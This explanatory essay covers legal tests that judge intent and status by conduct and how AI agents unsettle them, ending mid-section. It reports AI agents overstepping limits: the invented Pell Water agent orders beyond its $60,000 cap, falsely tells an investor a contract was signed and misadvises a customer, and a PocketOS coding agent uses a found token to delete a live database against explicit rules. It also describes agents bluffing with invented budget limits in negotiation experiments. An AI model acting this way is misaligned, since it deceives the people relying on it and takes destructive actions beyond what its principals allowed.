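# Legal tests that judge by conduct, and what AI agents do to them

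## Why law judges people by their conduct

Many legal rules depend on something nobody can observe, such as whether a person meant to make a promise, intended to deceive, or put creative work of their own into a book. Courts decide these questions by looking at words, acts and appearances. A rule that decides someone's status or state of mind in this way is a behavioural test. The underlying fact is what the conduct points to, such as a mind, a responsible person with assets, or human creative effort.

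Courts judge people by their conduct for two reasons. Minds are hidden, so conduct is usually the best evidence of them. Other people also have to act on appearances, so they need some protection when appearances mislead them. With human beings the two reasons mostly lead to the same result, and judges have seldom had to choose between them. For most of legal history, the conduct and the underlying fact were usually found together, so it rarely mattered which of the two a court cared about. Only people could write a purchase order, reassure an investor or draw the pictures for a brochure. Software built on AI models now does all of these things, sometimes with very little human effort. Lawyers disagree about what should happen to the tests as a result, and much of their disagreement goes back to the two reasons for judging by conduct.

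### Hidden minds and visible acts

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, gave the classic account of why law judges conduct in lectures he published in 1881. He accepted that legal liability grows out of blame, but wrote that law "only works within the sphere of the senses" and that a man may have as bad a heart as he likes if his conduct stays within the rules. Holmes imagined a defendant who testifies that he thought carefully about what a prudent man would do, and then did it. Even if the jurors believed him, the judge would tell them that his opinion of his own prudence is irrelevant and that they must decide for themselves whether he was prudent.

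Holmes's reasoning was partly practical, since nobody can accurately measure another person's powers and limitations. He put more weight on the needs of neighbours, who depend on a certain average of conduct from each other. A man born hasty and awkward does them as much damage as one who is careless by choice. Holmes allowed exceptions for incapacities that everybody can recognise. A court does not blame a blind man for failing to see, and it expects a small child to take only the precautions a small child can. The external standard was therefore always based on an assumption about the actor, that he was an ordinary adult or differed from one in a few familiar ways.

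The most famous example of why the law needs to protect people who rely on appearances comes from contract law. In December 1952, in a Virginia restaurant, a man named Lucy offered A. H. Zehmer $50,000 for a farm that Zehmer had bought more than ten years earlier for $11,000. Zehmer wrote out an agreement on the back of a guest check. When Lucy objected that it said "I" instead of "we", Zehmer rewrote it and got his wife to sign. He later testified that he had been drunk and was bluffing to make Lucy admit to not having the money. He had whispered to his wife that it was a joke.

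The trial court refused to enforce the sale. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia reversed that decision and ordered the Zehmers to sell. The judges cited evidence that the deal was serious: about forty minutes of discussion, the second draft, the clause about title, and Lucy's pocketing of the paper without anyone asking for it back. They also held that even if Zehmer had been joking, Lucy did not know it and had good reason to think he was serious. The next day Lucy arranged for his brother to put up half the price, and soon afterwards he hired an attorney to examine the title. Zehmer's secret intention would have counted only if Lucy had known of it.

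In the first part of the opinion, the court uses Zehmer's conduct as evidence of what he meant. In the second part, it judges him by his conduct regardless of what he meant, so the contract would stand even if the court had a perfect record of his thoughts.

Criminal courts use conduct as evidence of a defendant's state of mind. The New Jersey Courts' model jury charge states that purpose, knowledge and similar states of mind "cannot be seen" and that jurors can determine them only by inference from conduct, words or acts. Under a similar Massachusetts model instruction, *Intent* (2009), jurors may infer that people ordinarily intend the natural and probable consequences of what they deliberately do. The notes to that instruction warn that a judge who tells jurors the law *presumes* such an intent commits an error, because the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the defendant.

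In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man had carried off spent bomb casings from government land, and the trial judge treated the taking as enough to show an intent to steal. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the jury had to weigh the taking together with the man's testimony and all the surrounding circumstances. He knew whose land it was and had not asked permission, but the casings lay rusting in heaps, he took them openly, and he admitted it frankly. If he truly believed the casings had been abandoned, he did not intend to steal them.

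*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) concludes from cases like these that legal intent is a tool courts use to decide when legal effects attach and who should bear the blame, and that it has never been a simple report on inner mental states. This describes the farm sale very well. It seems less convincing for the bomb casings, where the jurors had only indirect evidence of the defendant's state of mind but were still trying to determine what it was.

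### Five tests

Courts apply behavioural tests all over the law. Five of them now meet AI systems regularly, and their bare elements are as follows.

A legal agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, the relationship depends on two outward signs of agreement. The principal "manifests assent" to the agent acting for the principal and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction from a federal appeals court, adds that the agreement may be oral or implied and that the agent need not be paid. Both definitions describe agents as persons.

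Fraud requires a state of mind called scienter. Open Casebook's *Public Company Regulation* treats the elements of securities fraud as essentially those of ordinary fraud: a false or misleading statement about something material, made with scienter, and a victim who relied on it and lost money as a result. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) defines scienter as "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud", which excludes carelessness. The Court left open whether recklessness could suffice, and many lower courts accept recklessness about the truth.

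In negligence law, a defendant is liable for harm caused by using less care than a reasonable person, meaning an ordinarily prudent one, would use in the same circumstances. Holmes's favourite example was a Massachusetts case about a man who raised a stick to separate two fighting dogs and struck a bystander in the eye. The injured man had to prove that the defendant had not used ordinary care, and it did not matter how careful the defendant thought he had been.

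In US copyright law, an author is the person an original work comes from. A work is original if the author created it without copying and it shows at least a small degree of creativity. The author must also be a human being, as a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center summarises. People have usually assumed that a work met all these conditions if it looked creative and had a person's name on it.

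US law treats an investment contract as a security, so the seller must register the offering with the government unless an exemption applies. Under the Supreme Court's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946), a deal is an investment contract if people put money into a common enterprise and expect its profits to come "solely from the efforts of others". The sellers had offered strips of a Florida citrus grove along with a contract to tend the trees. The Court looked past the land deeds and found that the buyers were getting a share in somebody else's fruit business.

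### When conduct stops being evidence

A little arithmetic shows why such tests work and what can stop them working. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a court wants to know whether the sender of a detailed, confident order for goods has a real buyer's intention behind it. Among senders who have the intention, 90% produce an order that looks like this. Among those who lack it (pranksters, say, or people testing a website), only 5% do. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two rates:

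0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18

A court would multiply the ratio by the odds it gave the intention before seeing the order. Even odds would become 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If only one sender in ten was serious to begin with, odds of 1 to 9 would become 2 to 1, or about 67%, so strong evidence can still leave plenty of doubt when the intention is rare.

Now suppose a machine produces the same order 90% of the time whether or not anybody intends to buy. The ratio is then 0.90 ÷ 0.90, or 1, so seeing the order doesn't change the odds that somebody intends to buy. Sincere buyers send the order as often as before, and a judge who reads it will find nothing odd about it. It is no longer evidence of intent because such orders, which used to be rare when nobody intended to buy, are now just as common in that case.

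In practice the change would be gradual, because machines would at first account for only some of the cases where the underlying fact is absent. The table uses the same invented numbers and starts from even odds each time.

| Machines' share of the cases without the underlying fact | How often the conduct appears in those cases | Evidence ratio | Chance that the underlying fact is present |
|---|---|---|---|
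| 0% | 5% | 18 | 95% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 6.7 | 87% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 1.9 | 65% |
| 100% | 90% | 1 | 50% |

Even a modest share of machines cuts the ratio by well over half. The table also suggests a partial remedy, since the old ratio of 18 still holds for the human orders if the court can find out which orders came from machines.

Courts compare rival explanations for a defendant's conduct. *CALCRIM No. 225. Circumstantial Evidence*, a California jury instruction published by Justia, says jurors may infer criminal intent from circumstances only if no other reasonable conclusion fits. The bar is lower at the opening stage of a private securities fraud lawsuit. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, a 2007 Supreme Court ruling requires the inference of scienter (a culpable state of mind) to be "at least as compelling" as any innocent one. Under either rule, if software makes false statements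 nobody asked for, a defendant has a new innocent explanation to offer.

The arithmetic does not affect reliance. A supplier who ships goods because of a machine-written order has relied on it just as Lucy relied on the guest check. A test meant to protect the supplier can therefore still do so when the order has no value as evidence of a mind, provided that somebody is responsible for the order and can pay.

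### Four kinds of trouble

AI systems can upset a behavioural test in four separate ways, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

In the simplest case, shown in the bottom row of the table, conduct satisfies the test even though the underlying fact is absent. Examples are the order that no buyer intended and the drawing that looks like an illustrator's work when the only human contribution was a request for a drawing.

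Sometimes harm occurs but nobody has the state of mind the law requires. An investor might lose money on a false statement made by software. The business owner who set up the software did not know about the statement, the company that built it has never heard of the investor, and the software has no mind of the kind that fraud law recognises. Gervais and Nay regard such cases as increasingly common, in which no human intended the act but it looks too purposeful to be a mechanical accident. Legislators have noticed them too. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) points to recent statutes in California and New York that refer to AI models engaging in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This wording describes the act without addressing whether there was a guilty mind.

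Negligence law has a different difficulty because its standard is a human being. Holmes's prudent man has ordinary eyesight, an ordinary memory and limited time. An AI system can read a thousand product sheets far faster than he could, yet may miss something that any shop assistant would have noticed. The exceptions for blindness and childhood were workable because everyone knows roughly what a blind man or a child can do. Few people know this about AI systems, whose strengths and weaknesses also change from one version to the next.

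The last problem is gaming, in which someone arranges the conduct or the appearance to get a legal result without the underlying fact. Gaming is much older than AI. The U.S. Supreme Court guarded against it when it applied the securities laws to the citrus groves "regardless of the legal terminology" in the papers. AI systems make gaming easier because they can produce convincing conduct in large quantities and try variations until one passes.

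### A company run by an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and acts towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. The name implies nothing about legal status, and an AI agent may or may not resemble the legal agent described above. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) contrasts such systems with language models that only produce text on request. An agent makes a plan and carries it out using tools such as search engines and spreadsheets. OpenAI's Operator, an early product released in January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by clicking and typing in a web browser.

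By late 2026 AI agents do much more than that. They write and test whole programs, buy things through accounts their users connect, send and answer email, and work in teams on jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. Often nobody approves the individual steps. In an example that Kolt calls a "non-hypothetical", a founder gives three agents a startup's market research, prototype and investor pitch, and they work without human oversight after the first instructions.

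Pell Water, an invented company of the same sort, sells household water filters online in the United States. Joan Pell founded it and is its only director and employee. She pays a developer for access to an AI model and uses it to run an agent with access to the company's email, website chat and bank account. She has instructed the agent in writing to keep products in stock, keep investors "informed and confident", help customers choose, produce sales material and manage a rental pool. She reads a one-page summary every Friday.

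The brief forbids any order above $20,000 without Pell's approval. In March she wrote to a supplier that "our purchasing assistant handles all orders now". She did not mention the limit or say that the assistant was software. In May the agent negotiated a price for filter housings and ordered $60,000 worth. The supplier shipped them, but Pell does not want them.

An investor considering buying $100,000 of new shares emailed to ask whether the county hospital had signed its supply contract. The agent replied that it had, but the company's files held only an unsigned draft. Pell had never told the agent to say anything false, and she learned of the exchange after the investor had paid.

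A customer with a private well and a new baby asked the AI agent in a website chat which water filter cartridge would remove nitrate. The agent recommended a carbon cartridge, which does not remove nitrate, and the baby fell ill. The agent could have checked the manufacturer's data sheet, which does not list nitrate among the substances the cartridge removes.

Pell typed one sentence asking the agent for a brochure of twelve friendly pages with watercolour-style drawings. The agent produced four versions. She picked one, swapped two of its pages and put her name on the back cover. A rival firm has since copied the drawings.

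The rental pool began with a sale of 10,000 digital tokens at $100 each, which raised $1 million. On its website, Pell Water calls the tokens "membership passes" and promises holders a share of the rent from filtration units in restaurants. The agent decides which units to buy, where to install them and how much rent to charge. The holders have no part in these decisions. Pell can switch the agent off at any time, but otherwise she leaves the pool alone.

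## First view: people answer for their tools

At Pell Water, the AI agent wrote both the $60,000 order and the email about the hospital contract. On the oldest of the four main views on such cases, this changes very little. On this view, the agent is a tool, and courts should apply their behavioural tests to the people who built it, deployed it or used it. Courts have plenty of practice in judging conduct like Joan Pell's. She chose the software, connected it to the company's email and bank account, set its goals and decided to look in once a week.

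On this view, the user forms the relevant intention before the program acts. By putting a program in charge of purchasing, Pell gave good evidence that she meant the company to stand by the program's orders, including ones she never thought about. This holds even if the order itself is no evidence that she wanted filter housings.

Judges reasoned this way about much simpler machines. The Singapore Court of Appeal drew on two English examples in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). In a 1971 case about a car park, Lord Denning held that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. A 2007 English High Court case involved insurers who had set their criteria in advance and let shared software issue policies. Each policy bound the insurer even if nobody at the company yet knew it existed.

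Holding people and companies liable is also practical, because they have money to pay damages and the prospect of paying gives them a reason to be careful. If handing a task to software removed the liability, firms would have an incentive to automate the tasks most likely to get them sued. People who disagree on much else support holding them liable. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). That same month Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, called for enforcing existing laws against AI companies (Common Dreams, *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*, 2026).

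### Electronic agents

American legislators wrote a version of this view into contract law around 2000. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute, as has the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", as worded in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, which was on the state's books in March 2026. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000) has the same rule and a second one for a person who deals with a program. Under the second rule, a shopper at an online checkout can make a contract by clicking, provided the shopper is free to refuse and has reason to know that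 the click will complete the purchase.

Congress passed a federal counterpart, the *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (2000), known as E-SIGN. Its definitions, in the U.S. Code's title on *Commerce and Trade*, describe an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action", wholly or partly without human review at the time. An AI purchasing agent easily fits this definition. The word "agent" is misleading, though, because the same definitions list who counts as a person, from individuals to government agencies, and leave out programs. An electronic signature must also come from "a person with the intent to sign", so the intent has to belong to the person using the electronic agent.

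Under these laws, Pell Water could not escape the order for filter housings just because no human looked at the deal. But E-SIGN also requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it is supposed to bind. Agency law determines whether an order for three times the agent's spending limit meets that condition. The drafters of the uniform act were also thinking mainly of programs that follow preset instructions. They foresaw that software might one day learn from experience and change its own instructions, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

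### Autonomy as a defence

California has dealt with the same issue for lawsuits over harm. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, added by Assembly Bill 316, took effect on January 1, 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

No defendant was known to have won with such an argument when the legislature took up the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), although Air Canada had tried one over its chatbot. Two business groups, Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce, said they understood the bill's aim but feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) records amendments that September to clarify which defences and evidence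 remained available. The Assembly then approved the final text by 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

The amended law lets a defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim, as the Senate committee pointed out. The statute is therefore narrower than it first looks. If the parents of the sick baby sued Pell Water, the company could not plead that the agent acted on its own when it recommended the carbon cartridge. It could still try to show that nobody had reason to expect such a recommendation. In many cases both arguments will use the same facts.

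The current FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, took the tool view further at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, where he objected to language that treats AI agents as independent actors. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, quotes the remark and also reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR over incidents involving agents.

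Ferguson also claimed that when companies had blamed a system for escaping their control, the logs showed it had been following instructions. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports this claim alongside a case that complicates it. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database in about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, but it stayed within the access people had left open to it, since the token allowed the deletion and the cloud provider's platform required no confirmation.

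The PocketOS case suggests that the tool view is stronger on access than on instructions. Its supporters also need to specify which people are responsible, because the company that trained the model, the firm that built the coding product and the customer that ran it each controlled something different. Ferguson's own record on this question is fairly cautious. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake reviews. According to Brinsa, he argued that a company selling a product with lawful uses should answer for a customer's deception only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would break the law. In his Austin remarks, Ferguson described how he means to enforce existing law as chairman, and no court has yet adopted that position.

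### Thirteen trades in Singapore

The most careful court discussion of the tool view so far concerns software with no AI in it. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market-maker, constantly posting offers to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own quoting program. The program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges, and Quoine's exchange ran short of ordinary offers.

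Two customers had been trading with borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency. With so few offers left, the exchange's software calculated that they might be unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading company whose program used a fallback price when it detected too few offers. The fallback was 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04. In thirteen trades at about that price, B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12. The exchange, Quoine, found out the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

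Quoine relied on the law of unilateral mistake, under which a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. In Singapore, a court may also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on somebody's state of mind, but no human on either side knew about the trades as they happened.

The trial judge considered the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the relevant part of the code. On appeal, the majority agreed that the programmer's knowledge was what mattered, but included what he learned up to the time of the contract. Otherwise, a trader who discovered a fault in the market could leave the program running and profit from the fault, then argue that the code predated the discovery. The question was whether the programmer had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would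 accept the offer, and had acted to take advantage of that.

Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who designed the program, had not. The courts accepted that he included the fallback price to keep the software running and to protect the company if a trade happened at that level, which he thought unlikely. He learned of the breakdown only after the trades. The majority held, in any case, that the customers had made no mistake about the terms, because both programs had worked as designed. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would function. B2C2 won on breach of contract.

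Lord Mance, dissenting, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who trade through them do not accept whatever results from an obvious malfunction. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the facts. B2C2 had in effect answered that question the next morning, when it sent Quoine a message reading "Major Quoine database breakdown". He would have let Quoine undo the trades, since no third party stood to lose.

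Both opinions treat the programs as tools. The majority asked what a particular human actually knew or should have known beforehand, and Lord Mance asked what a sensible human would have concluded afterwards.

### When nobody wrote the strategy

The majority limited its reasoning to "deterministic" programs, which always give the same output for the same input. It added that such a program "does not have the capacity to develop its own responses". These properties are separate, because a trained AI model can be repeatable, with its settings frozen and no randomness in its output, even though no person chose its responses. The court's method works only if a person chose the responses, because it reasons backwards from what the program did to somebody's reason for making it do that.

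Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a model by trial and error to make as much profit as possible. The model might have learned to post absurd prices whenever offers ran short, because forced buyers sometimes pay them. Nobody would have picked the figure of 10 bitcoin or had a reason for it. The programmers would have known nothing about that strategy, so a court that judged by their knowledge would let B2C2 keep the money. A rival whose programmer had written the same strategy to catch mistaken buyers could lose the money from the same trades. Companies would then be safer the less they knew about what their systems had learned.

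Parts of the judgment offer some protection against this. A company that saw the pattern in its trading records and let the model run would have the necessary knowledge from then on. The majority also said that programmers "are not expected to be prophets", so it is enough that they had the general type of mistake in mind. A court might decide that anyone who trains a model purely for profit ought to expect it to exploit other people's errors. Relief on that basis would still require unconscionable conduct, which is hard to find when the people involved didn't notice anything.

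Lord Mance's question works better for learned behaviour because it doesn't require a programmer, but it provides less certainty. The majority objected that the parties had chosen to trade without a right to review the results, and that his approach would let them revisit a finished deal.

The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's mistake doctrine, examines how the law might develop for systems that run without human involvement. Even with ordinary software, Boonen had designed almost all of B2C2's program himself, and the inquiry would be harder if a team had written it, since each programmer might have known something different.

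### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the general form of this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could know how it would behave and could control it. A machine that learns can change its behavior after it leaves the factory, so its maker cannot predict what it will do, and its operator cannot supervise every step. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame either of them for some of the machine's acts, and that nobody else is left to blame.

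Lawyers now raise the same objection. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whom Stanciuc quotes, warned that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". According to Zweifel-Keegan, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators. But Ohm gave a US Senate subcommittee an example of the problem in the autumn of 2026. The main federal hacking law requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, and a company whose agent breaks into one unasked may not have intended to.

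Defenders of the tool view reply that deploying an unpredictable system is itself a human act. Someone who knows that a system is unpredictable can limit its access, test it or require approval for risky steps. Pell did this with purchases, though only through a written instruction that the agent could ignore. She took no such precautions with investors. She told the agent to keep them "confident", let it write to them unsupervised and relied on a weekly summary. A court can ask whether that was sensible without deciding who, if anyone, meant to deceive the investor.

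This seems a good answer to Matthias when someone was careless. The law rarely requires a careless person to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen, so Pell need not be excused just because nobody predicted a particular email. The answer is weaker when everybody was careful. A company might test an agent thoroughly, restrict its access and watch it closely, and the agent might still cause harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Nobody has then acted wrongly, so the victim bears the loss unless the law drops the requirement of fault. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would drop it for developers, making them responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

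The tool view is weaker still where the law requires intent. Giving an agent too much access may be careless, or even reckless, but the person who does it seldom intends the particular break-in or lie that follows. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Their bill fits the tool view well because it judges what the developers themselves did or failed to do. But it would hold them liable for poor safeguards, which is a different wrong from hacking, and there might still be nobody who intended the hack.

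## Second view: read intent from what the AI does

If an AI agent breaks into a computer unasked, a court that takes the tool view may find that nobody intended the break-in. Supporters of a second view would let the court treat the agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the person or company behind the agent. They need not claim that the software has a mind, because they regard intent in law as a way to assign responsibility, and point out that courts already find intent in things that have no minds.

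Their best example is companies, which US courts have convicted of crimes for more than a century. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed jurors to add up what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. Courts also interpret individual intent broadly. A person who deliberately avoids finding something out can count as knowing it, and in tort law a person who acts while substantially certain that harm will follow intends that harm, even without wanting it. Gervais and Nay conclude that judges should ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the rule, and need not decide whether the system can really intend anything.

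The comparison with companies has a weak point, though. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that corporate criminal liability still presupposes a guilty human whose intent the court can attribute to the company. The jurors in the bank case pooled what employees knew. When an AI agent does something nobody foresaw, there may be no human knowledge to pool.

### The intentional stance

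This view has its philosophical roots in Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Dennett described predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals and acted sensibly on them. For example, someone playing against a chess program assumes that it wants to win and has noticed her exposed queen, so she moves the queen without studying the program's code. Her assumption is worth making if it predicts the program's moves correctly, whatever is going on inside the machine.

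Samir Chopra and Laurence White brought this way of thinking into law with *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), which examined how agency law might attribute a program's knowledge and actions to its user. According to Mukherjee and Chang, Chopra and White were thinking of sophisticated but predictable programs, such as a shopping website, whose behaviour people could trace to human instructions. Gervais and Nay think newer systems have made the stance a practical necessity. An AI agent adapts to what it encounters over hours of work, and a judge learns very little from a mechanical description of it.

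Supporters of this view also respond to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a program's purposes are only borrowed from its designers. They reply that a company's purposes are borrowed too, and that courts have never treated this as a problem.

The intentional stance is a theory of prediction, however, and it works even on simple devices. A homeowner can predict what a thermostat will do by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees. Nobody would hold the thermostat's owner liable for an intentional wrong on that basis, so a court needs a further test to decide when apparent purpose should matter.

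### Three layers and five factors

Gervais and Nay begin by separating three layers of legal analysis. Status concerns whether something is a legal person with rights and duties. Attribution concerns whose intent and responsibility a court should find in an act. Governance concerns how risk is managed, through means such as liability rules, regulation and insurance. At Pell Water, the AI agent has no status and cannot be sued. A court could still attribute the email about the hospital contract to the company as a deliberate falsehood. Whether firms like Pell's must carry insurance or keep logs is a matter of governance.

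For attribution, they propose five factors. The table applies them to that email.

| Factor | What favours treating the conduct as intentional | The email to Pell Water's investor |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system chose steps or strategies that no human specified | Nobody told the agent to mention a signed contract |
| Goal persistence | It kept adapting towards one objective | One email cannot show this |
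| Induced reliance | Its design invites people to trust it | It answered for the company when an investor asked |
| Opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why it acted | Pell cannot explain the answer, though the developer might |
| Deployment context | The field is risky or the users are vulnerable | Finance, one of the risky fields they list |

The factors have no fixed weights, and the same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. Gervais and Nay welcome that flexibility. They would not let a criminal court find the AI system itself guilty, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. They think prosecutors should instead ask whether the people who released it were reckless.

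Only autonomy and persistence are evidence of purpose. The other three factors are mostly reasons to hold someone liable. Opacity is the oddest of them, since a court that cannot find out why something happened would normally have less reason to infer intent. Gervais and Nay count it toward intent because defendants would otherwise benefit from using systems that nobody can explain. That is a decent argument for requiring the defendant to explain what happened, but it doesn't make the conduct more likely to have been purposeful.

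### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Their main courtroom example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the AI company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. According to her complaint, he had become addicted to the company's Character.AI app and felt he was in love with a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge takes the complaint's allegations as true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

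The judge let most of the case proceed. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but the judge was "not prepared to hold" at that point that they were speech. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed. On negligence, the judge reasoned that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public.

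Gervais and Nay read the order as proof that courts can deal with artificial agency without calling an AI system a person. They argue that the company optimised the chatbot's apparent empathy to keep users engaged, so a court can treat the resulting harm as a consequence of intentional design. They also warn against reading too much into the case.

The warning seems right. The judge's reasoning on design and duty concerns what the defendants built and released and does not depend on the chatbot having any intention, so supporters of the tool view could accept all of it. The court also dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle before a jury heard the evidence. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days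 to complete the settlement or seek to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

### Fifty broken servers and a hundred negotiations

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave in the ways that lead courts to infer intent in people. In the first, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system. The test environment repeatedly caused failures: software components went missing, the agent was denied access to files, another program occupied the server's network port, and settings became corrupted halfway through. The order and severity of these failures varied at random across fifty trials.

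The agent never switched to a different goal in any of the fifty trials, even when it gave up. When a command failed, it tried other approaches and almost never just repeated the command. It sometimes changed programming languages or wrote by hand a component it could not install. In several trials that counted as giving up, it left behind complete code that the broken environment could not run. The agent finished most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together. Gervais and Nay suggest that it started over with a new design in those trials because small workarounds were hopeless.

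In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in each of a hundred sessions. The buyer's agent had to keep the cost down, keep its options open and get access to the source code. The seller's agent had to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a negotiating script. Every session ended in agreement, usually in less than half the permitted rounds. The agents wrote terms that nobody had suggested. They also bluffed, inventing budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

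Neither experiment had a comparison group, and the article does not name the model or give the completion rates. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and made the first evaluation of the results, with little human steering. Fifty trials is also a small sample, since an agent that switched goals 6% of the time would go fifty trials without a switch about one time in twenty.

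The missing comparison matters more than the numbers. A short installation script might try three download sites in turn and stop with an error message if all of them fail. It would never switch goals either. If simple software and purposeful agents both score zero, the score cannot help a court tell them apart. The improvised routes are better evidence, because no such script could rewrite a missing component in another language. A useful study would have put the script, the agent and some human programmers through the same failures and counted the improvisations.

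Even then, persisting at debugging is quite different from having a criminal purpose. When a burglar returns to the same locked door three times, his persistence helps jurors infer a goal that he denies. In the server experiment, the researchers gave the agent its goal. Its persistence showed that it would stick to an assigned task, which is what a supporter of the tool view would expect of a good tool. The hard cases involve harm that nobody assigned. The coding agent at PocketOS also persisted with its login problem, but that is little help in deciding whether it deleted the database on purpose, as a step towards something else, or without understanding what the command would do.

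The bluffing comes closer to the legal problem, since the agents made false statements that nobody had requested. But human negotiators often bluff, and a model trained on human writing may have picked up the habit. It is also hard to interpret the fact that the agents reached a deal every time. Gervais and Nay take it as a sign that the agents were consistently oriented towards reaching a deal, but a buyer set on a low price would probably walk away sometimes.

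The experiments are more convincing as evidence of what people who deploy agents ought to know, which is another use Gervais and Nay make of them. A company that has read about agents inventing budget ceilings can hardly claim to be surprised when its own agent does it. This argument doesn't depend on the machine having intent, so it would fit the view of Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions.

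### Changing one fact

Some offences cannot be defined without intent. Under a 2010 US statute, a trader commits "spoofing" by placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts. Cancelling orders is otherwise lawful and common. So if a bank's self-taught trading program cancels most of its orders, the bank cannot tell from the cancellations alone whether the program is spoofing.

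A formal definition of intent for algorithms, modelled on English and American criminal law, offers a way to find out. It has four conditions. An agent that takes action *a* directly intends a result *x* if:

- it could have taken some other action instead;
- it is able to observe or infer *x*;
- by its own estimate *a* can cause *x*, even if success is unlikely;
- it aims at *x*, which means that it would have acted differently had *a* been unable to bring *x* about.

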